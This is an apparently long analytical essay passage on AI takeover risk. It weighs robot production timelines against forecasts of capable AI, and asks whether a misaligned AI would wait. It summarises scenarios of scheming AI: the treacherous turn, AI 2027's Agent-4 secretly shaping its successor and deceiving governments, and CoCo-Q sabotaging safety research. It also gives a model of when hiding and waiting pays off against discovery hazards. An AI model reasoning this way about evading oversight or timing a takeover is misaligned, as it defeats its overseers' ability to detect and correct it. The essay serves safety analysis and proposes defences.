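The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Eightfold growth, for example, takes three doublings. The formula leaves out the mines, power stations and chip plants that AI would also have to run, so the true date could be later. It also leaves out robot arms and other specialised machines, which could make the date earlier.

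### Starting from 60,000 robots a year

Another quarter of strong growth would bring Counterpoint's count of humanoids for 2026 to about 60,000.

From there, production must double about 4.1 times to reach a million robots a year and 10.7 times to reach 100 million. If each robot lasts three years, building a million a year sustains a fleet of 3 million. That roughly matches Cotra's suggestion that millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough. Building 100 million a year sustains a fleet of 300 million, which is within Lee's range of 100 million to a billion.

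The table shows how many years after the end of 2026 output reaches each level, for four different doubling times. The second column shows how long robots take to become capable enough.

| Output needed | Wait for capable robots | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million a year | None | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 million a year | 5 years | 7 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
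| 1 million a year | 10 years | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| 100 million a year | None | 5 | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| 100 million a year | 5 years | 10 | 16 | 26 | 37 |
| 100 million a year | 10 years | 15 | 21 | 31 | 42 |

Humanoid output has recently doubled about every six months, a pace Denain and Rivière consider anomalous. The average doubling time for all the types of robot they counted is about three years. Under their more cautious estimate, output would double every 9 to 12 months after a jump in demand. The bank J.P. Morgan expects slower growth in the United States. It forecasts 300,000 to 400,000 robots in 2030 and about 1.5 million in 2035, a doubling time of 26 to 31 months (Reuters, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*).

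Growth is unlikely to stay at one speed. If output doubled every six months until it reached a million robots a year, and every two years after that, it would take about 15 years to reach 100 million.

The rows with a wait assume that output stays at 60,000 until robots are capable, but factories can expand while engineers improve the software. If output doubled every year during a five-year wait, it would be 1.9 million by the time the robots were capable, and the wait wouldn't delay reaching 100 million. But customers might not buy 1.9 million robots that can't do much, so the actual timeline probably falls between the rows with a wait and those without.

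Disputes about how many robots exist today matter less than they seem to. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) also reports the Chinese industry body's count for the first half of 2026, which is nearly twice Counterpoint's. If it is right, we should subtract about one doubling time from each figure in the table. If we instead count only the 18% of shipments that went to factories and warehouses, we should add about two and a half.

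The number of robots an AI needs matters much more if robot production grows slowly. Going from a million robots a year to 100 million takes about three years if output doubles every six months, and about 20 years if it doubles every three years.

### When AI could plan against people

Nobody measures how well AI can plan against people, so forecasters use other milestones. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

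Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that this horizon was doubling about every six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says it doubles roughly every four months. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, so at either rate AI would reach month-long software tasks during 2027.

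AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier in the next one.

One of the group's methods has the same form as the formula for robots. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when AI makes coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028.

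The starting figure is uncertain. AI Futures Project cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff estimated the speed-up at about four times, and a METR study that measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times but probably underestimated the effect. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months.

Kokotajlo also thinks events are moving at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in 2025. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious, giving it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

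The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. But the definition is demanding, because the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

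These milestones are only proxies for P. An automated coder could arrive well before a competent planner, because a program can be tested in seconds, while a plan against people may take months to fail and allow no second attempt. Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand, although the same models write excellent code. The institute's milestone could instead arrive after a competent planner, because an AI could plan a takeover without being better than most accountants and translators.

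### How slow is slow enough

It seems reasonable to try both 2030 and 2050 for P. Suppose people need a ten-year window, a figure chosen only for illustration. Rearranging the formula gives the fastest growth in robot output that would leave them ten years:

$$D = \frac{P + 10 - C}{\log_2(N/N_0)}$$

| Output AI would need | Wait for capable robots | Doubling time needed if P is 2030 | If P is 2050 |
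|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million a year | None | 41 months | 100 months |
| 1 million a year | 5 years | 27 months | 86 months |
| 100 million a year | None | 16 months | 38 months |
| 100 million a year | 5 years | 10 months | 33 months |

If a competent planner arrives in 2030 and needs 100 million robots a year, robotics doesn't have to be slow for the physical limit to matter. Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2030 implies a doubling time of 16 months, which would be fast for almost any other industry. Even at that pace, the limit would last a long time because AI had arrived so early.

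If the planner arrives in 2050 and a million robots a year are enough, the physical limit would matter only if robot output doubled no faster than about every eight years. Output of robot arms has grown that slowly, but they are an old product with a settled market.

So the embodiment objection is most useful to someone who thinks AI will become dangerous within a few years. Someone who expects no competent planner before 2050 gets a ten-year window only if robotics falls short for another 34 years, and engineers could do a great deal in that time. That person has a good reason not to worry about a takeover soon, but the reason is AI's slow progress, not its lack of a body.

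### Whether better AI would speed up the robots

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the two dates are independent, so that the arrival of a competent planner would not change how fast people improve and build robots.

Binder argues that capable robots would follow almost directly from AI that can do every remote job. Such an AI would have to be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting physical events, because jobs like mechanical engineering and animation require them. Those skills would be enough for it to operate machinery. He thinks the machinery has been good enough for a long time, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

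This argument is persuasive about understanding a physical task but less so about reacting quickly. An animator can spend a day on one second of movement, but a robot has to respond to a slipping glass at once. The argument also covers only AI that can do *every* remote job. An AI that was good at strategy and persuasion but poor at engineering might be a competent planner years before it could run a robot.

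Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would learn to control robots extremely fast, and that producing the robots would be more of a bottleneck. Like Todd, he expects companies to convert car factories to make robots. At first, the companies would also pay millions of people to do the building, and the AI would direct these workers through their phones. The factories would make mining machines, construction machines and machine tools as well as humanoids.

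Kokotajlo has guessed that the world could be making a billion humanoids a year about a year after superintelligence arrives. Starting from 60,000, that is 14 doublings, one every 26 days. He points out that grass doubles every few weeks, so physics doesn't rule out that speed. But he offers grass as an upper bound on how fast a self-reproducing robot economy could grow, and says growth would not start that fast.

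Converting many car factories at once could make robot production jump suddenly instead of doubling steadily. But Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a car plant takes at least six months, and that making enough gears would take longer. Someone would have to build the machines that cut the gears, then the gear factories, then the robots. Even if superintelligence cut each of these steps to three months, large-scale production wouldn't begin until nine months into the year.

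A billion within a year therefore looks much too high. But the window would still be short if Kokotajlo were wrong by a factor of 100, because the world would be making ten million robots a year within a year. Denain and Rivière think people would need about three years to reach that rate without such help.

### Why more intelligence might not help much

A neuroscientist and an economist at the University of Pennsylvania give the best reason to expect a smaller effect. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that physical work limits what any amount of intelligence can achieve. They divide the economy into physical work, M, and intelligence, I, and combine them in a formula that economists often use for capital and labour:

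$$Y = \left[\tau M^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Y is total output, τ is the weight of the physical part, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input is of little use without the other. With τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, chosen for easy arithmetic, output is 1 when M and I are both 1. Raising I to 10 raises output to 1.8, and raising I to 100 raises it to 1.98. No amount of intelligence can raise output above 2 unless M also grows. If ρ were positive, output would have no such ceiling.

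Körding and Marinescu illustrate the physical bottleneck in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* with a baseball batter, who could not hit a ball that is out of reach even with an infinitely better brain.

They also present evidence that physical things improve slowly. American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to build. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. The price of getting AI to do a given task currently halves about every six months.

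They also mention a long-running study of children with very high IQs, most of whom did fairly well in life, though not all were outstanding. This evidence is less relevant. The study compared people with other people, all of whom had one body and the same 24 hours a day, so it can't show what a million copies of an AI could do with a factory.

One reader of Kording and Marinescu's article objected that intelligence can also design robots and better ways to make them, so an increase in I can raise M in the formula. Kording and Marinescu don't rule this out, but they treat physical capital as almost stationary compared with AI because it has grown so slowly in the past. Their limit applies to a given stock of machines, and the formula doesn't specify how fast AI could add to that stock.

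Past robot prices are also a doubtful guide to future ones. Binder points out that industrial arms were expensive to program, so the total cost stayed high even when the arm itself got cheaper. Prices can fall faster when more people can use the product. Chinese companies have undercut Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots by more than 90%, according to Denain and Rivière, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

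Kording and Marinescu's argument is therefore strongest for the first months after a competent planner appears, when the planner has only the machines people have already built, and much weaker for the following ten years.

Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, and that without its help robot output would double every year and reach 100 million a year in 2037. Todd guesses that its help would speed this up two- to tenfold. The window would shrink from 6.7 years to 3.3 years with a twofold speed-up, and to eight months with a tenfold one. If robotics had been on a much slower path, with a ten-year wait for capable machines and output doubling every two years, the same range of speed-ups would shrink the window from 27 years to between 3 and 14.

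A long window is therefore possible only if robotics stays slow even after AI becomes good at engineering and management. An AI that could plan against people but was not superintelligent would speed up robotics less than a superintelligence would, and people could decide not to let it work on robots at all. But a company that refused its help would risk losing the market to a competitor that accepted it.

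The two dates could also move together for reasons unrelated to AI's help. A shortage of chips or investment would probably delay both and leave the window about the same length.

### Signs to watch for

Some observations would move one date much more than the other.

| Observation | What it would change | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Robots do new tasks reliably in places they have not seen | Capable robots arrive sooner | Shorter |
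| Orders from factories and warehouses double every year | Output grows faster | Shorter |
| Gear makers expand much more than fourfold by 2030 | Output can keep growing | Shorter |
| Robots repair one another for months without help | Each robot lasts longer, so AI needs fewer new ones | Shorter |
| Better language models soon make robots more dexterous | Capable robots arrive soon after the planner | Shorter |
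| Sales stall once laboratories and theme parks have enough robots | Output grows more slowly | Longer |
| AI runs a business well for a year while robots still fail at housework | The planner arrives first | Longer |
| AI progress stalls but robotics continues | The planner arrives later | Shorter |

As the last row shows, a shorter window isn't always bad. If AI progress stalled or a government slowed it down, people would have more time before a dangerous planner existed, though less of their protection would come from its lack of a body. A longer window can be bad if it is longer only because the planner arrived early.

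When capable robots will arrive is the hardest date to track, because companies choose what to demonstrate. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) mentions a promising approach by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, who score whether robots demonstrated today can do each physical task in O\*NET, an American database of what workers do in each occupation. If researchers repeated this every year, they could see how quickly the share of tasks robots can do was growing. That share would still overstate how useful robots are, since a robot can demonstrate a task without doing it reliably.

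Orders will give an earlier signal. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects more noticeable growth in factories and warehouses in the first half of 2027, especially among logistics companies and makers of cars and consumer electronics. If those customers finish their trials and order thousands more robots, the six-month doubling time will seem less likely to be a product of small numbers. Otherwise, the slower doubling times in the table will become more plausible.

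J.P. Morgan lists hands, actuators, "the brain" and production capacity as the bottlenecks for humanoids. Better AI could improve the brain with a software update, but the other three require factories. The average time it takes to build a factory may therefore be the best single test of whether the date robots arrive is independent of the date a competent AI planner arrives. If it stays near 25 months while AI gets much better at engineering and management, Kording and Marinescu's limit is holding. If it falls to six months, a competent planner could bring the robots forward by years.

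## Whether delay buys safety or a misaligned AI simply waits

A long delay helps people only if they are safer at the end of it than at the beginning. A misaligned AI that still needed human labour could spend the time behaving well, making itself useful and helping to build robots, then act against people once the robots could do their work. In that case, slow progress in robotics would postpone a catastrophe without making it less likely.

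### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of reversal a treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" when it is strong enough and pursues its own goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why the same goals could produce both behaviours. An agent that can't take what it wants by force does better by trading, and one that its operators can still shut down has a reason to seem friendly, but neither reason applies to an agent that nobody can stop.

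Bostrom imagines years of evidence that smarter machines are safer, with driverless cars crashing less often and military robots harming fewer bystanders as they improve. People then apply that lesson to an AI whose intelligence makes it more dangerous. A good record during the delay would prove little, because a well-meaning AI and a misaligned one that was waiting would both behave well.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned to wait. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, an AI with the goal of maximising a power station's output might work honestly with the staff for years, and consider getting rid of them only when robots could do their jobs. The difficulties of waiting would not stop such an AI, because it would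 have nothing to hide until it changed its plans.

### How an AI waits for robots in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's group wrote the most detailed version of the waiting argument in *AI 2027*, in the ending where an American company keeps racing a Chinese rival. The company's model, Agent-4, doesn't have the goals its developers intended, but it doesn't try to escape from its data centre. The company will let Agent-4 help design the next model, Agent-5, as long as Agent-4 seems loyal, and Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027 Agent-5 might be able to carry out a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gains influence as an adviser and lobbyist instead.

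During 2028, AI directs human workers building factories in special economic zones. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to adopt a jointly designed replacement, Consensus-1. People believe it will serve humanity, but it serves the two misaligned AIs. It then waits longer than a human plotter would, because more robots make success more certain and each quiet week makes people trust it more. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

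*AI 2027* acknowledges that much of its scenario is guesswork. In that scenario the wait is short, with less than three years between Agent-4's appearance in September 2027 and the attack. The scenario's million robots a month is at least four times the rate that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030 without help from such AIs. If the robots took 20 years, the AIs would have to keep up the deception about seven times as long.

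### What waiting requires

An AI that waits has to keep its goals through retraining or pass them on to the models that replace it. It also has to get through the wait without people stopping it or a rival AI acting first.

Developers keep training their models, and training can change a model's goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the usual argument that a scheming AI's goals would survive, which is that the AI already does whatever earns high scores in order to gain power later, so its underlying goal doesn't need to change. Carlsmith doubts that training would leave the goal alone so neatly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to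 love well-stacked bricks, and would be unlikely to gain the skill without otherwise changing.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with another objection. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples would both aim for high scores if they were scheming. Training on those scores would therefore not favor either goal, and the first could drift into the second.

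An AI might tolerate some drift in its goals. Carlsmith suggests that a paperclip maximiser would still be fairly happy to hand power to a maximiser of blue paperclips. An AI might also expect its developers to change its goals even more if it rebelled and failed. But an AI that would tolerate a small change each year might not tolerate the total change over 20 years.

Some goals would expire before the robots arrived. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI cares about getting gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to wait. More goals would expire during a ten-year wait than a three-year one.

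A new model will usually replace the old one well before then. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 can't escape from its developers but GPT-8 will be able to. Even if GPT-6's goal survives training, GPT-6 gains nothing by behaving well unless GPT-8 shares that goal. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers three ways a successor might still serve an early AI's interests and finds problems with each.

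A later AI might share an earlier one's goals if their training was similar, but developers could deliberately vary the training data between models. The later AI might reward the earlier one for its help, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand. The earlier AI might also shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so in secret and with little feedback, and its own developers had failed at the same task. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 manages this because it consists of 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed. That might be enough, but a weaker AI could not count on succeeding.

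Bostrom points out that an AI that expected a like-minded successor might not mind its own destruction. It might even deliberately break down in an interesting way, so that engineers think they have learned something and trust the next model more.

Rivals give a misaligned AI another reason to hurry. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that a rogue AI "cannot just wait around forever", partly because another AI with different goals might appear and destroy it. The AIs in *AI 2027* avoid this conflict by merging their interests in Consensus-1. A bargain between two AIs is plausible, but titotal doubts that thousands of AIs with very different training could trust one another to keep such a bargain. Carlsmith adds that a model at a second-tier company might expect little or nothing from a general AI uprising, even if it succeeded.

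A misaligned AI's plan can survive being noticed. In the *AI 2027* scenario, researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage them. An oversight committee still votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese company is only two months behind.

These obstacles make it hard for one particular AI to carry out a long plan, but they protect people much less against misaligned AI in general. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an AI would see it as a catastrophe if its strange goal were replaced by another strange goal, while people would hardly care about the difference. Carlsmith's doubts about whether GPT-6 would scheme give no reason to trust GPT-8. If people are still building misaligned AI when the robots are ready, it won't matter much whether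 that AI has waited for years or is new.

### When waiting pays

The same essay argues that a misaligned AI may have to act before it is ready. The AI would weigh how fast its chances of success were improving against the rate of "goal decay" and the risk that its developers abandon it.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this could work. Let p(t) be the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds if the AI makes it after t years. Let h be the yearly hazard that someone first discovers and stops the AI, or replaces it. The chance that it lasts t years is e^(−ht), so its overall chance of success is

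$$V(t) = p(t)\,e^{-ht}$$

The AI gains by waiting a little longer as long as

$$\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)} > h$$

A misaligned AI waits as long as the percentage growth rate of its chance of success exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose that chance starts at 5% and grows at 40% a year. The rates compound continuously, so a hazard of 20% a year leaves the AI an 82% chance of lasting one year.

| Years waited | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall chance if h is 20% | Overall chance if h is 60% |
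|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 55% | 17% | 1.5% |

With a hazard of 20% a year, the AI does best to wait about seven and a half years, until success is practically certain, though it has only a 22% chance of lasting that long. With a hazard of 60% a year, each year of waiting lowers its chance of success, so it does best to act at once, even though it will fail 95% of the time.

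The difference between the two values of h could come entirely from whether new models share the old model's goals. Suppose the yearly hazard is 10% for discovery and 50% for replacement. If every new model has different goals, h is 60%. If four out of five new models would pursue the old model's goals, only a fifth of the replacement hazard counts, and h falls to 20%. Varying the training between models would therefore make waiting less attractive to an AI, although it wouldn't make the new models better aligned.

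Robots might make a misaligned AI's chance of success jump instead of rising smoothly. Suppose it stays at 5% for ten years, then jumps to 90% when robots can do without people. At a hazard of 20% a year, the AI has a 14% chance of lasting ten years, so waiting gives it a 12% chance of success. That is better than 5%, so it waits. At 2% a year, waiting would succeed 74% of the time. At 60% a year, the AI has only about one chance in 400 of lasting ten years, so it does better to act now.

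A delay in robotics helps most when people are likely to discover a misaligned AI and stop it. If nobody is looking, the AI can wait until robots are available. With a hazard rate of discovery of 2% a year, people have an 18% chance of finding the AI within ten years, and with a rate of 30% they have a 95% chance.

The model leaves out the possibility that the AI never tries to take over. In a Redwood Research story, developers in March 2028 are using a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q, which knows it has no realistic chance of taking over. It commits small acts of sabotage in safety research but mostly does as it is told, and it never attempts a takeover. Its successor, released that December, is also misaligned and eventually takes over. CoCo-Q is under time pressure, but it gives people no warning.

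A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggested that a weak AI might instead trade with people, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values. That would be much better for us than a takeover attempt, and it would reveal that the AI's goals differ from ours.

### Early attempts as warnings

AIs could also act too early by mistake. titotal simulated 1,000 malevolent AIs that each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after 7.5 years. With three, the first attacker has a reasonable chance of being properly prepared.

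The simulation assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes. Copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, and only a few companies train the leading models, so the smaller numbers seem more relevant. titotal would count successive versions as separate AIs, which raises the number again. The simulation also fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, as titotal acknowledges.

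The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions are little evidence about whether a misaligned AI would wait. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that overstep to finish a task or cheat to look successful. Such agents are not waiting for a better opportunity, and an agent that was waiting would try to avoid causing incidents.

A failed attack would help only if people responded well. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is pessimistic about the response. It argues that superintelligent AI won't make clumsy attempts, so any warning will come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame that system's weakness and promise that a smarter model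 will fix the problem. The page also notes that Covid didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic.

titotal gives examples of the opposite. The Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed airport security for at least 20 years. People do sometimes overreact to a new danger, so it is hard to predict what they would do about a failed takeover.

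People might also react too slowly. The Real AI's *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI clearly went rogue. The players agreed to unplug the world's AI servers, but they needed a few months to do it, and they lost.

As Cotra and Lee discussed, the AI would still need human labour until robots arrive, so people would have a better chance of recovering from an attack before then than after. But an AI foolish enough to attack too early might also release a pathogen without considering who would run the power stations.

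### What people could do with the time

Alignment research is the most direct use of the time because it could give the next model better goals, whereas detection only finds bad ones. AI could do much of this research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes eventually letting AI do virtually all the work of aligning its successors, but only if people have good reason to believe it isn't scheming against them. Otherwise they would be giving a misaligned AI the opportunity that Agent-4 used.

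People could also get better at spotting misaligned AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts to obtain resources without permission. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* argues for an early warning system for AI takeover. A patient AI would try not to show these signs, so researchers would also need ways to examine what happens inside a model.

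One unusual proposal is to pay an early AI to confess. Redwood Research suggests promising a donation to a foundation that would act on the AI's behalf. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety work and report security flaws. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon is short of time and has few better options. People also have an advantage over any future AI that might want the early AI's help, because they already exist and can negotiate now.

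The AI may doubt that it will be paid, though, and an AI with a good chance of taking over would probably refuse. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and check soon, which would require less trust.

International agreements could buy time too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he wants more research into hardware that lets countries check where AI chips are and what they are doing, because the United States and China won't trust each other's promises. He also wants AI companies to be more open, and thinks it would be unacceptable for the public to find out six months late that a company had fully automated its AI research.

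### Watching the robots

Robots are easier to count than copies of a program. A government that tracked precision gears as well as chips could probably notice a secret factory making millions of humanoids, because the factory would need far more gears than the world now makes. But in *AI 2027*, governments approved the factories that make the robots, so counting the robots would not have helped unless someone had also limited how many one AI could control.

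Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, explain why stopping a large fleet could be slow. People might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to switch robots off. A permanent network connection would let operators stop them remotely, but hackers could also use it to break in. Robots that can work on their own hardware could remove a limiter that engineers had fitted.

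Rules and tests would need to change as well. Alt and colleagues note that current safety standards mainly prevent harmful collisions and don't cover a robot that gently hands a knife to a toddler, or harm that appears only several steps later. Robots' models may also learn to recognise a simulated test and behave differently in it, and realistic tests with real machines are expensive.

Some precautions against these problems are easier to take while fleets are small. Owners could give each robot an off switch that neither its software nor the AI directing the fleet can reach. They could also practise shutting down whole sites and use models from several developers so that one misaligned AI doesn't control every robot. Power stations and waterworks could keep enough trained staff to run without robots.

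Each precaution costs money, and an owner with a reliable fleet will be tempted to skip it. The precautions would also work better against an AI that had only recently gained control of robots than against one that had spent years advising the robots' owners on security.

### Dependence and complacency

People may become less able to stop a misaligned AI over time. Alt and colleagues warn of "physical gradual disempowerment", in which people redesign workplaces around machines and forget how to do the work themselves. They compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled to change back. The longer this goes on, the fewer plants could run without their AI, even if everyone agreed it was dangerous.

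Robots could also replace people whose refusal to cooperate is now a safeguard. Alt and colleagues point out that a coup needs the support of soldiers, and that a heavily automated army would need far fewer soldiers. They mainly have human leaders in mind, but a misaligned AI would benefit in the same way.

A long period without disaster could make people careless. In *AI 2027*, the researchers who had warned about AI become the butt of jokes, and some admit they were wrong. If real people reacted like this, they would spend less on detecting misaligned AI, and some governments might drop the precautions that had made it risky for such an AI to wait.

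In the model, dependence on AI raises p, and complacency lowers the hazard, h. If the hazard were 60% at first but fell to 20% as people relaxed, an AI that had survived the early years would gain by waiting from then on. The physical bottleneck would remain, but it would give the AI time to prepare while people did less and less to find the AI.
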